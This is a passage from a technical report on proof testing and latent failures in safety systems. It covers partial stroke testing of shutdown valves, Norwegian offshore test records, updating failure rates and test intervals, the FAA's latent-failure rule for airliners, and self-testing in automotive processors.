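If an owner relied on the 80 per cent figure, the safety function could therefore drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1 while the calculation still gave SIL 2.

Doing fewer full tests saves production, avoids the dangers of shutting down and restarting, and spares the valve some hard closures. Nigri and colleagues report that companies which used to shut down for maintenance every year now tend to do so every two years, because materials have become more reliable and preventive maintenance has improved. The companies use partial tests to make up for the longer gaps between full ones. However, even if PFDavg stays the same, the mix of likely failures changes. With 70 per cent coverage, a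 sticking valve goes undetected for a quarter as long as before, but a leaking seat for 2.75 times as long. Rausand and Lundteigen add that failures to close or seal completely may become more frequent if crews seldom close the valve.

Kriescher argues that owners could do partial tests every year instead of every six months, and full tests every two years instead of every year. His evidence is weak. He built a fuzzy inference system, a set of if-then rules for combining imprecise expert judgements, to reproduce the results of component analyses. The one data set that he says would allow both intervals to double was synthetic. For that set, the system estimated partial test coverage 22 percentage points higher than the analysis it was supposed to match. Kriescher himself says these partial test results seem overly optimistic.

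*Functional Testing of Valves* found that the emergency shutdown valves at Kollsnes needed full tests every 0.54 to 0.89 years to meet SIL 2, even with partial tests. The plant was testing them only once a year. For a separate system that protected a pipeline from high pressure, partial tests allowed an interval about 76 per cent longer. A plant therefore has to calculate what SIL its existing interval achieves before it uses partial tests to extend it.

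### Proof test or diagnostic test?

Kenexis classes the partial stroke test as a diagnostic because it lets a crew find and repair a failure quickly. HSE treats the quarterly partial test in its example as a proof test because failures are not found and corrected within the repair time assumed in the calculation. Risknowlogy's *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test* also classes a monthly test as a proof test, even if it is fully automatic. Ali, writing for the valve manufacturer Emerson in *Partial Stroke Test for Final Elements*, points out that IEC 61511 excludes faults found by proof tests from diagnostic coverage.

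HSE and Risknowlogy have the stronger case, because a self-check in a transmitter finds a fault within an hour or so, while a quarterly valve test leaves one hidden for six or seven weeks on average. Calling the valve test a diagnostic makes little difference to PFDavg if the analyst uses the right interval. Treating the example valve's partial tests as diagnostics, with every fault found and repaired within a day, would lower its PFDavg only from 0.0077 to 0.0070.

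The analyst can make a larger error when adding the full test, because partial tests lower its coverage just as self-checks lower a transmitter's proof test coverage. exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing* gives the example of a ball valve whose full-closure coverage falls from 60 to 28 per cent. An analyst who still used 60 per cent would calculate that 440 FIT of failures remained hidden, when the true figure was 792.

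The name matters most for redundancy, because IEC 61508 lets designers use fewer devices when a larger share of failures is safe or detected. Nigri and colleagues start with a valve that has a safe failure fraction of 80 per cent. They then count failures found by partial tests as detected, which raises the fraction to 92 per cent. They conclude that a single valve can then reach SIL 3, which would have required two valves at 80 per cent.

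If the partial test is a proof test, the fraction stays at 80 per cent and the valve still needs a spare. The claim also fails on PFDavg. Even with continuous partial tests and perfect yearly full tests, the 788 FIT of failures that partial tests cannot detect would give a PFDavg of 0.0035, which is in the SIL 2 range. To reach SIL 3, the plant would have to close the valve fully at least every 15 weeks, but partial tests were introduced to avoid such closures.

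## What Norwegian offshore test records show

Companies that produce oil and gas off Norway must report their safety-equipment test results each year to the regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil). For 2025 they reported about 95,000 tests of ten kinds of equipment on production installations, with 644 failures. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the main report on offshore risk trends, gives the totals for each year since 2002. These figures come from equipment in service, unlike the coverage estimates for shutdown valves, which came largely from component lists and judgement.

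### What counts as a failed test

Havtil's *Krav til selskapenes rapportering av ytelse av barrierer* (2018) sets out what companies must report and defines what counts as a failure for each type of equipment.

| Equipment | What it does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detector | Senses smoke, heat or flame | The control logic receives no signal that would raise an alarm |
| Gas detector | Senses leaking hydrocarbons | The prescribed test gas or test filter does not produce a signal at the upper alarm limit |
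| Riser shutdown valve | Isolates the platform from a pipeline | It closes too slowly or not at all, or leaks too much when closed |
| Blowdown valve | Releases gas to lower the pressure in the plant | It opens too slowly or not at all |
| Downhole safety valve | Shuts off the well below the wellhead | It does not close, or leaks too much when closed |

If a plant's risk assessment has not set a closing time for a riser valve, the limit is four seconds per inch of valve size, with a cap on the total. The industry also wanted a "degraded" class for valves slower than two seconds per inch. A valve that takes three seconds per inch would fall in that class, but it passes in the regulator's figures.

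Each test covers only part of a safety function. A detector test stops at the input to the logic, and a valve test starts at the logic's output and includes the solenoid. Companies report only the numbers of tests and failures, not the causes or the time since the previous test.

### Results for 2025

The industry sets its own limits for the fraction of tests that fail. Havtil calculates this fraction in two ways. If installation j had xⱼ failures in yⱼ tests, and n installations did tests, then

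Overall fraction = Σxⱼ / Σyⱼ

Mean fraction = (1/n) × Σ(xⱼ/yⱼ)

The overall fraction gives every test the same weight, and the mean gives every installation the same weight.

| Equipment | Tests | Failures | Overall fraction | Mean fraction | Limit | Installations over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.13% | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.29% | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
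| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.76% | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% | 26 of 85 |

Which valves meet their limit depends on the average used. Riser valves meet it on the overall fraction but not on the mean, while the reverse is true for downhole valves. Havtil compares the mean with the limit but recommends looking at both averages. The overall fraction is the better guide to how likely a randomly chosen downhole valve is to fail its test.

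The next table shows how the overall fraction has changed.

| Equipment | 2005 | 2015 | 2025 | Worst year since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.39% | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.39% (2005) |
| Gas detectors | 0.71% | 0.52% | 0.29% | 0.98% (2008) |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.76% | 2.3% (2020) |
| Blowdown valves | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% (2022) |
| Downhole safety valves | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.2% (2020) |

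Both kinds of detector have stayed within their limit since 2005, although gas detectors came close to it in 2008. The English summary of the same results (Havtil, 2026) also averages the mean fraction over three years to smooth out yearly swings. On that measure, blowdown valves reached their lowest level in 2025, at 1.2 per cent. This was still over the limit, which the industry had relaxed from 0.5 to 1 per cent in 2016. Downhole valves have been over their limit since 2013 but have improved slowly in recent years. Riser valves improved from 2021 to 2024 and then got slightly worse.

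Installations differ widely, but some of the spread is chance. An installation does 19 riser valve tests a year on average, so one failure gives it a failure fraction of about 5 per cent, five times the limit. If every installation did 19 tests and had a true failure probability of 1 per cent, about 12 of the 70 would exceed the limit in any one year, compared with the nine that did in 2025. The long-run averages are better evidence of real differences, because a typical installation has done hundreds of tests since the records began. These averages are over the limit at 33 installations for riser valves, 39 for downhole valves and 43 for blowdown valves.

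### From a failure fraction to λDU and PFDavg

The fraction of tests that fail, F, is an estimate of the probability that a device has failed just before its test, which is about λDU·T, so

λDU ≈ F / T

PFDavg ≈ F / 2

Downhole safety valves failed 205 of 7,316 tests in 2025, so F is 0.028. Norwegian operators normally test these valves every six months (4,380 hours).

λDU = 0.028 / 4,380 = 0.0000064 per hour, or 6,400 FIT

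PFDavg = 0.028 / 2 = 0.014

This is in the SIL 1 band. With the mean fraction of 0.019 instead, PFDavg is 0.0095, just inside SIL 2.

If the tests were a year apart, λDU would be only 3,200 FIT, but PFDavg would still be 0.014. An engineer can therefore estimate PFDavg directly from the regulator's data, which do not include the test interval T, but has to find T elsewhere to get a failure rate. Assuming yearly tests, the 2025 figures give about 150 FIT for a fire detector and 330 FIT for a gas detector.

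The factor of two also matters when comparing the industry's limits with SILs, because a valve that fails 2 per cent of its tests has a PFDavg of 0.01.

Companies count closing tests and leak tests of riser valves separately. In 2025 there were seven failures in roughly 840 closing tests and three in roughly 480 leak tests. If a valve has to both close and seal, the two failure fractions should be added, which gives about 1.5 per cent. The overall figure of 0.76 per cent is about half that because it is calculated as if the two tests of one valve were tests of two valves.

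Failures that the test misses add to the true PFDavg without appearing in F.

The number of failures found can be more informative than the fraction of tests that fail. In 2013 companies did 58,407 fire detector tests and found 119 failures, or 0.20 per cent. In 2025 they did 43 per cent fewer tests, partly because they had lengthened test intervals, and found 42 failures, or 0.13 per cent. If the same detectors had kept failing at the same rate, the longer intervals would have raised the fraction to 0.36 per cent and left the number of failures found each year near 119. Either the detectors became more reliable, or there were fewer of them, or the tests and records changed.

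### SINTEF's failure rates for valves

Ottermo and colleagues' SINTEF handbook gives a hidden failure rate of 2,300 FIT for shutdown valves above the seabed. They observed 248 hidden failures in 1,846 valves at ten facilities between 2006 and 2019. This rate is near the top of the range that Kriescher found in reliability databases, although it leaves out the solenoid. It gives a PFDavg of 0.010 with perfect yearly tests, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Self-checks detect only about 5 per cent of dangerous failures in these valves.

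An average for all shutdown valves can be badly wrong for a particular one, because larger valves fail more often.

| Valve size | Hidden failure rate (FIT) | 90% confidence interval (FIT) | PFDavg with yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 inch | 1,300 | 600 to 2,600 | 0.006 |
| 1 to 3 inches | 1,700 | 1,300 to 2,200 | 0.007 |
| 3 to 18 inches | 3,000 | 2,400 to 3,700 | 0.013 |
| Over 18 inches | 7,000 | 5,100 to 10,000 | 0.031 |

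Location matters about as much as size. Rates at individual facilities ranged from 1,100 to 6,900 FIT. The facility with the lowest rate had 21 failures, while the overall rate predicts about 46, so chance does not explain all of the variation. The fluid is one likely reason. For ball valves larger than three inches, Ottermo and colleagues suggest doubling the rate in dirty or corrosive service, based partly on expert judgement.

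The regulator's figures don't show such differences. For example, the regulator groups all gas detectors together, while the handbook treats catalytic, infrared and other types separately. Ottermo and colleagues also warn that the regulator's data mainly cover test results and normally omit failures that staff discover between tests, which makes the equipment look more reliable than it is. They therefore use these data only for selected equipment, such as downhole safety valves and the deluge valves that release firewater.

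### Random and systematic failures

SINTEF's handbook gives an estimated "random hardware fraction" for sensors, logic units and final elements. This is the share of dangerous undetected failures that comes from random hardware faults; the rest are systematic failures. Like the handbook's coverage figures, these estimates rely partly on expert judgement.

The share can decide which SIL a valve appears to meet. Suppose half of a shutdown valve's 2,300 FIT were random. An analyst who followed the IEC and counted only random failures would use 1,150 FIT and get a PFDavg of 0.005 with yearly tests, comfortably within SIL 2. The valve's actual PFDavg would still be 0.010.

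Test records alone are not enough to work out the share. Hauge divides systematic failures into those that a test can normally detect, such as a detector left in bypass after the previous test, and those that appear only in a real demand, such as a software error introduced in a logic update. The regulator's totals include the first kind, mixed with random failures, but not the second, however many tests the companies do.

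A systematic fault can also repeat, because the same mistake affects many devices. Ottermo and colleagues found two facilities with a disproportionate number of valve failures, typically because of one recurring cause or doubts about how staff had classified the failures. They counted each failure there as a quarter of a failure, which reduced the total from 248 to 215. These two facilities must therefore have had about 44 of the 248 failures, or 18 per cent. Counting those failures in full would have given a rate of 2,700 FIT instead of 2,300.

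Reducing the weight is reasonable for a new plant where the same mistake will not recur, although a different one may well occur. For a facility that still has the problem, the reduced figure is too low. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021), which draws on the same review of some 30,000 maintenance notifications, therefore gives separate guidance for design calculations and for following up equipment in service.

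### Updating the test interval

A plant starts with a failure rate assumed during design and gradually collects its own failure data. *Updating the failure rates and test intervals in the operational phase* (Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2009) describes a Bayesian method for combining the two and adjusting the test interval. The method uses the design rate as a first estimate and revises it as data accumulate.

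The engineer chooses the design rate, λdes, and a cautious higher estimate, λcons. The gap between them expresses how uncertain the design rate is. Two quantities follow:

β = λdes / (λcons − λdes)²

α = β·λdes

The design rate then carries the same weight as a record of α failures in β hours of service. If the plant observes x failures in t hours, the updated rate is

λop = (α + x) / (β + t)

A wider gap makes β smaller, which gives the plant's own experience more weight. The new test interval that keeps PFDavg at its design value is the old interval multiplied by λdes/λop.

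Hauge and colleagues apply this to 35 blowdown valves with yearly tests and a design rate of 2,900 FIT. The cautious estimate is twice that rate, so α is 1 and β is about 345,000 hours. In three years, or 920,000 valve-hours, one failure was found.

λop = (1 + 1) / (345,000 + 920,000) = 0.0000016 per hour, or 1,600 FIT

The calculated test interval is 12 × 2,900/1,600, or about 22 months. The method allows only certain intervals, so the engineer rounds down to 18 months. The engineer can at most double or halve the interval at one time, and must consider the 90 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate before doing either. Some qualitative rules also apply before the final decision.

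The result depends heavily on a few failures. The table applies the same calculation and rounding to other outcomes. Its last column gives the probability of each outcome if the design rate is exactly right, in which case the expected number of failures at the plant is 2.7.

| Failures in three years | Updated rate (FIT) | Calculated interval (months) | Interval chosen (months) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
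| 0 | 790 | 44 | 24, after the extra check | 7% |
| 1 | 1,600 | 22 | 18 | 19% |
| 2 | 2,400 | 15 | 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 11 | 9 | 22% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 9 | 6, after the extra check | 15% |

Even if the valves failed at exactly the design rate, the plant would have about a one-in-four chance of lengthening the test interval. Moving to 18 months would then raise PFDavg from 0.013 to 0.019. The plant would be more likely to err on the side of caution, with about a one-in-two chance of shortening the interval. Repeating the calculation as more data arrive should correct either mistake.

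Larger groups of devices make the estimate steadier. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020) applies a Bayesian update to groups of comparable equipment, such as all of a facility's level transmitters. The method assumes that all devices in a group have similar failure rates, so an engineer who adds dissimilar valves to get more data may shorten the test interval for reliable valves and lengthen it for unreliable ones. Instead of comparing failure rates, the method can also compare the PFDavg achieved in service with the PFDavg allowed for the function. A plant whose original design exceeded the requirement can then use that margin.

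A record with no failures can prove little about the failure rate. Lee, Khakzad and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach to Update the Failure Rates of Safety Barriers*, studied a pressure relief valve in an ammonia plant. Neither that valve nor three similar ones had a recorded failure, and the estimated rate for the valve fell from 4,350 to 2,970 FIT. They suggest that general industry figures may be too pessimistic for this plant. But the industry average they cite is 1,170 FIT, well below their final estimate. At that average rate, the four valves would have about a 70 per cent chance of no failures in their combined service of about 36 valve-years, so the record is weak evidence against that average.

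### When the figures mislead

Moving a stuck valve shortly before its test can free it, as with the latches at Salem. Havtil requires companies to report a valve's first closing in a test, so they cannot record a second, successful attempt instead. The rule does not help if a technician or an ordinary shutdown moved the valve earlier that day and nobody recorded the result. Suppose 4 per cent of valves would stick on their first closing after a year, and moving them beforehand frees three-quarters of those. The tests then show a failure fraction of 1 per cent, which implies a PFDavg of 0.005, when the true value is 0.02. Companies can include unplanned closings in the reported data, so recording how each valve behaved in a shutdown can give them extra evidence.

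Overdue tests do not appear in a failure fraction either, because a valve with an overdue test adds nothing to the year's failures until someone tests it. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations, measured in hours, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Safety-critical work was late on several installations. The backlog covers more than proof tests.

A better test can make the same equipment look less reliable. Suppose that 1.4 per cent of a group of valves develop a hidden failure each year. A yearly test with 60 per cent coverage finds failures in 0.84 per cent of the valves, which is within a 1 per cent limit. If the company improves the coverage to 90 per cent, the recorded rate eventually settles at 1.26 per cent, above the limit, although the valves are now safer. The rate is much higher in the first year because the new test also finds old failures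 that the previous one missed. After ten years without an overhaul, these would add about 4.2 percentage points, bringing that year's total to about 5 per cent.

This makes long trends hard to interpret. The overall failure fraction for downhole valves rose from 0.8 per cent in 2002 to 4.2 per cent in 2017. The valves may have deteriorated, but stricter tests or fuller reporting could also explain the rise. Companies have also used somewhat different criteria for the pressure at which a relief valve must open, according to Havtil. A company can separate deterioration from stricter testing in its own records by noting which step of the test revealed each failure. If failures that the old test would have found stay level while the new steps find more, the test has improved and the equipment has not become worse.

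## The airliner rule on latent failures

The Norwegian limits on failed tests, like PFDavg, apply to an average over many devices. A US rule for new airliner designs, in force since 26 September 2024, also limits the risk on an aircraft that already has a hidden failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long required the average chance of a catastrophe to be very low, but a design could meet that requirement and still let an aircraft fly for months in a state where one more failure would be catastrophic.

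The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the text of the rule (section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards) and the agency's replies to comments. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted nearly the same requirements in January 2020.

### Three accidents and fifteen repairs

In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed after a thrust reverser deployed in flight, killing 223 people. A thrust reverser turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. On the 767, two hydraulic valves acted as locks. One admitted hydraulic pressure, and the other directed it to stow or deploy the reverser. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the rule, describes a likely sequence. Contamination had left the second valve liable to move the wrong way under pressure, and nobody knew. A short circuit then opened the first valve,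 and the reverser deployed.

The FAA later ordered a third lock so that two failures could no longer cause the same accident. The agency believes that a hidden failure followed by a second failure probably also caused two Boeing 737 crashes, United Airlines Flight 585 in 1991 and USAir Flight 427 in 1994, which killed 157 people in total.

Between 2008 and 2017 the FAA issued 15 airworthiness directives (orders to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service) for hidden failures that could have combined with one other failure to destroy an aircraft. Several concerned Boeing fuel shutoff valves, which must close if an engine catches fire. A design error affected both the valve's control and the indication of its position, so a valve could stay stuck open for many flights without the crew knowing. The FAA ordered a daily check of the position indication on the 777.

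Another directive concerned a brake that holds the 747's wing flaps in place if their driveshaft breaks. Mechanics could not test the brake without disconnecting the driveshaft and removing a gearbox. The FAA ordered operators to replace the brakes with a different type, at a cost of about $16 million.

### Latent and significant

The FAA first proposed to define a latent failure as one that is not apparent to the flight crew or maintenance personnel. Brazil's aviation authority objected that maintenance personnel do find such failures during periodic checks. The FAA's guidance now defines a latent failure as one that nothing detects or signals when it occurs. Boeing and others wanted the definition to cover only failures that stay hidden for more than one flight, but the FAA refused to add a time limit.

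A latent failure is "significant" if it would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more specific failures or events. A catastrophic condition means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Hazardous conditions include a large reduction in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, and serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew. A failed reading light is latent until someone tries to switch it on, but it is not significant.

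Manufacturers have to eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical and, where they cannot, minimise the time it stays hidden. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on complying with the rule, recommends automatic monitoring over periodic checks wherever monitoring is practical and reliable. A monitor can also fail undetected, so if a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the manufacturer has to show that the failure and the loss of its warning are extremely unlikely to occur together.

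The duty does not apply if the system would still meet the rule's average limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions with the latent failure already present. Manufacturers therefore do not have to analyse hidden faults in systems with several other layers of protection. The exception does not cover a fault like the 767's contaminated valve, because one further failure would then cause a catastrophe, and the rule does not allow a single failure to cause one.

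### The test for two failures

Stricter conditions apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show all of the following:

| Requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Further fault tolerance is impractical | The number of such designs |
| With any one latent failure present, the average probability of a catastrophe from all the active failures that could follow is "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | The risk on an aircraft that already has the hidden failure |
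| For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000 | The chance that an aircraft has the hidden failure |
| The catastrophe is "extremely improbable", or about 1 in a billion per flight hour | The average risk over all flights |

An active failure takes effect at once, like the short circuit on the 767. Only the 1-in-1,000 limit appears as a number in the rule itself. The other figures come from FAA guidance.

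The practicality condition comes first, so a favourable calculation does not excuse a manufacturer from considering design changes. These could include a monitor that would reveal the first failure, or another lock that would keep the second failure from causing a crash. If the manufacturer rejects these changes, the FAA expects it to explain why, for example by showing that the design is state of the art.

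Both probability limits apply to the combined probability of the relevant failures. For example, once a certain valve has failed, any of four active failures might cause a crash. If each has a rate of 5 in a million per flight hour, their combined rate is 20 in a million, which is twice the limit, even though each rate alone is half the limit.

### Setting the inspection interval

To calculate the probability of a latent failure, the manufacturer multiplies its rate by the longest time it could be present, which is usually the time between inspections. For a hidden failure rate of one in a million per flight hour,

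0.000001 × T ≤ 0.001

T ≤ 1,000 flight hours

The FAA's cost analysis assumes that a large airliner flies 3,000 hours a year, so mechanics would have to inspect this part about every four months. If either of two such parts could combine with the same active failure, their probabilities would add and the interval would fall to 500 hours. The manufacturer counts flights instead of hours when failures depend on the number of flights, as they might for a part that works only at landing.

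The limit applies to the peak just before an inspection, which is twice the average. The example device has the same failure rate, counted in hours of continuous service, and would need a test about every six weeks to meet the airliner limit. But its PFDavg would stay within SIL 2 even with 2.3 years between tests.

Failures that the inspection misses accumulate, as with any proof test. If the inspection misses one failure in ten, and nobody overhauls the part during the aircraft's life of 28 years, or 84,000 flight hours, the probability from missed failures alone reaches 0.1 × 0.000001 × 84,000 = 0.0084, more than eight times the limit.

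### Why the average is not enough

The 1-in-a-billion limit is an average over all flights, most of which have no latent failure. The FAA calls this "average risk", and it calls the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition, such as a latent failure, "specific risk". If a latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the active failure has a rate of 1 in a million per hour, their product just meets the average limit. But passengers on an aircraft with the latent failure face a risk of 1 in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit.

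Different designs can have the same average. The table gives the longest inspection interval for a part with a latent failure rate of one in a million per flight hour, at different rates of the active failure. The calculation multiplies the latent failure's highest probability by the active failure's rate, as the FAA's guidance does. Using the latent failure's average probability instead would double the intervals in the middle column.

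| Rate of the active failure, per flight hour | Interval allowed by the average limit alone | Interval allowed by the whole rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 hours | None, because the remaining risk is too high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 hours, longer than the aircraft's life | 1,000 hours |

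In the fourth row, the average limit alone would allow more than three years between inspections. At that interval, two or three aircraft in a fleet of 500 would be flying with the hidden failure at any time. With inspections every 1,000 hours, usually none would be.

The expected number of accidents depends only on the average. The extra limits are useful partly because nobody should have to board an aircraft far more dangerous than the rest of the fleet. They also reduce the harm if either of the two estimates behind the average is wrong. If an inspection turned out to be useless and nearly every aircraft had the latent failure, a design in the first row could crash once in 10,000 hours. The limit on remaining risk keeps that worst case to about once in 100,000 hours. If the active failure proved far more common than expected, the 1-in-1,000 limit would keep the number of exposed aircraft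 small.

A limit on PFDavg gives neither protection. Consider two plants that both use the example device.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | One in ten years | One a year |
| Time between tests | One year | About five weeks |
| PFDavg | 0.0044 | 0.00044 |
| Unprotected demands | One in about 2,300 years | One in about 2,300 years |
| Probability that the device is dead just before a test | 0.0087 | 0.0009 |
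| Chance of an accident per hour while it is dead | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 |

Plant B has a better PFDavg than plant A but the same long-run accident rate. Under the airliner limits, plant A would fail because its device is too likely to have failed, although its remaining risk is close to the limit. Plant B would pass on the device but fail on the remaining risk, because demands are too frequent for it to run safely without protection, even briefly. PFDavg describes only the device, so it does not measure how dangerous the plant is once the device has failed.

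The limit on remaining risk is an average over a flight. If the second failure is more likely or more dangerous at take-off than in cruise, the risk during take-off can be higher than 1 in 100,000 per hour.

### Inspections that airlines cannot skip

An interval of 1,000 hours is useful only if the airline keeps to it. The rule therefore requires manufacturers to establish "certification maintenance requirements" where needed to prevent the failure conditions it covers. These are mandatory scheduled tasks that form part of the aircraft's certification.

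The safety assessment identifies candidate tasks, and a committee of experts decides which should become mandatory. The committee may leave out a task that another part of the maintenance programme already covers. The manufacturer lists the mandatory tasks in the Airworthiness Limitations section of the maintenance instructions, alongside the compulsory inspections for structural fatigue and fuel tanks.

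The FAA had recommended such tasks for years, and many manufacturers listed them voluntarily. In 2011 a joint task force of government and industry pointed out that no regulation required them. The FAA cites Alaska Airlines Flight 261 to show why they matter. The aircraft crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A screw mechanism that controlled its pitch had worn out from too little lubrication. The task for a part like this has to detect wear before the part fails.

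Boeing, Garmin and others wanted to restrict mandatory tasks to catastrophic and hazardous conditions. The FAA declined because a latent failure can also lead to a "major" condition, the next level down, and the ordinary maintenance instructions may not include a check for it. Airbus suggested changing the wording to say that the tasks "detect" failure conditions rather than "prevent" them. The FAA kept "prevent" because mechanics look for the latent failure to stop it from combining with other failures.

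Meeting the 1-in-1,000 figure for a significant latent failure may require complex or invasive work between flights. In that case, the FAA accepts that mechanics could make mistakes and that checking less often, at a proper maintenance facility, may be better. The manufacturer must still minimise how long the failure stays hidden. The FAA does not allow this flexibility in the two-failure test, where the limit is part of the law.

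### Where the numbers came from

Starting in the 1990s, separate working groups of regulators and manufacturers studied flight controls, engines and general system safety, but they recommended inconsistent criteria for latent failures. In 2006 the FAA asked a new group to produce one set of criteria for the whole aircraft, and the group reported in 2010. EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* (2014) based the European proposal on that group's results.

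The limits match what good designs already achieved. The earlier groups had judged 1 in 1,000 practical for flight controls and thrust reversers, and the new group found that existing safety analyses very rarely exceeded it. It chose 1 in 100,000 for the remaining risk because typical components were about that reliable, and a stricter figure might have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with good safety records. Neither number comes from a calculation of how much risk passengers should accept, so the limits mainly rule out designs that are worse than usual.

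The group recommended a latent failure probability "on the order of" 1 in 1,000. The FAA says that it and Transport Canada dissented because the phrase "on the order of" would have defeated the purpose of a clear limit. The final rule omits the phrase.

### Objections to the proposal

The FAA's 2022 proposal applied the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure that manufacturers could not practically eliminate. The avionics maker Garmin objected that a failure would have to meet the limit even if a catastrophe required three, four or five failures together. The FAA agreed, moved the figure into guidance for those cases, and added the exemption for systems that remain safe enough with the failure present. EASA's rule has no such exemption. The FAA does not expect the difference to matter much, because a manufacturer that uses the exemption has to make worst-case assumptions about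 the latent failure.

Air Tech Consulting opposed another change, which lets manufacturers show that a thrust reverser is extremely unlikely to deploy in flight instead of showing that the aircraft can survive a deployment. The firm cited three recent incidents. The FAA replied that in these incidents either the indication was false or the first lock failed and the second held. It added that it had already approved many designs because deployment was extremely unlikely, and argued that aircraft with large engines mounted close to the wing cannot meet the survival requirement in every phase of flight.

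The two-failure test applies only to combinations that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. Before the Lauda Air crash, service experience had suggested that a reverser deploying at high power would not be catastrophic, so the test would not have covered the 767's valves.

Manufacturers also disputed the cost. In 2022 the FAA estimated that the two-failure test would cost $15.8 million and save $24.6 million, entirely by avoiding future airworthiness directives. The cost figure included only 13.3 per cent of the engineering costs that Boeing and Cessna had estimated, because the FAA argued that the Boeing 787 already met most of the requirement. Without that reduction, the cost would have been about $38 million, more than the savings. By 2024 the FAA had brought its text so close to EASA's that it expected little or no extra cost, since manufacturers already had to meet the European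 rule.

The new rule applies to new designs and to sufficiently significant changes to old ones, but not to airliners already in service, so the FAA still has to deal with newly discovered latent failures in most of today's fleet through individual directives.

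## Self-testing processors in cars and data centres

The FAA prefers automatic monitors to periodic inspections, but a monitor can fail unnoticed. The processors that control a car's brakes and steering have both kinds of protection, with circuits that check results while the car is moving and tests that run each time it starts. Ordinary data-centre processors have few checks on their arithmetic. Since about 2016, data-centre owners have found that roughly one processor in a thousand sometimes produces wrong answers without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

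### How a chip computes wrongly

A processor works in steps set by a clock. In each step, signals pass through a chain of logic gates and must reach a register, which stores the result, before the next tick. A flaw in a wire or transistor can slow a signal by a fraction of a step. The delay does no harm if the signal normally arrives with time to spare. Otherwise the register stores a wrong value and the program uses it. *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing* (Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2024) sets out the views of engineers at Intel, AMD and Arm. The AMD contributors call this kind of flaw a small delay fault. It may appear only at certain voltages and temperatures or with certain programs, and the delay can grow as the processor ages.

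The error goes unreported because most of a chip's checks protect stored data. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) report in *Veritas* that designers usually leave arithmetic units unprotected because these units help determine how fast the processor can run. An error in an instruction or a memory address tends to crash the program, which reveals the fault, but an error in a number can pass through to the output.

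One processor at Meta calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, and rows went missing from a database as a result. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues explain in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) that such faults often depend on the data. A chip might calculate 3 × 5 correctly but give 10 for 3 × 4, so it will pass a test that doesn't include 3 × 4.

### Paired cores, protected memory and start-up tests

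A car's safety processor typically has two identical cores that run the same program in "lockstep". The second core, the checker, receives the same instructions and data slightly after the main core, often by two clock cycles. A buffer delays a copy of the main core's outputs by the same amount, and a comparator checks the two cores' outputs bit by bit. Only the main core controls the system. If the outputs differ, the comparator sends an error signal, and the chip resets or another circuit puts the system in a safe state. In power steering, for example, the circuit might switch off the motor and leave the driver to steer unaided.

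Because of the delay, a brief dip in the supply voltage hits the two cores at different points in the program, so it is unlikely to cause the same error in both. The comparator cannot show which core is wrong. It also misses errors that affect both cores equally, such as those caused by a software bug or a false sensor reading.

The cores often share a memory, which is protected separately by an error-correcting code. The code typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. When the processor reads the data, a circuit recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the differences show which one, and the circuit corrects it. The circuit can detect two wrong bits but not correct them, and it may miss three or more. Correction can also hide a permanent fault. If the circuit keeps correcting the same stuck bit and nothing records the corrections,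 nobody learns that a second error in that word could not be corrected.

Built-in self-tests run before the car moves. To test logic, the chip links its registers into long chains, shifts in a test pattern, runs the logic for one or more clock cycles and shifts out the results. It compresses these into a short number and compares that with the number a fault-free chip would produce. To test memory, it writes patterns to the cells and reads them back.

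### When the checker fails

If the comparator's output sticks at "no difference", the car drives normally because the main core still works, but nothing will stop that core if it later fails. An output stuck at "difference" would shut the system down at once, revealing the fault.

Normal driving cannot expose the first fault, because two healthy cores always produce the same output. The start-up test therefore has to feed the comparator unequal values and check that the error signal appears. It has to do this for every bit, or one dead input could go unnoticed. If the test reads the signal inside the chip, it does not check the wire to the circuit that switches off the motor.

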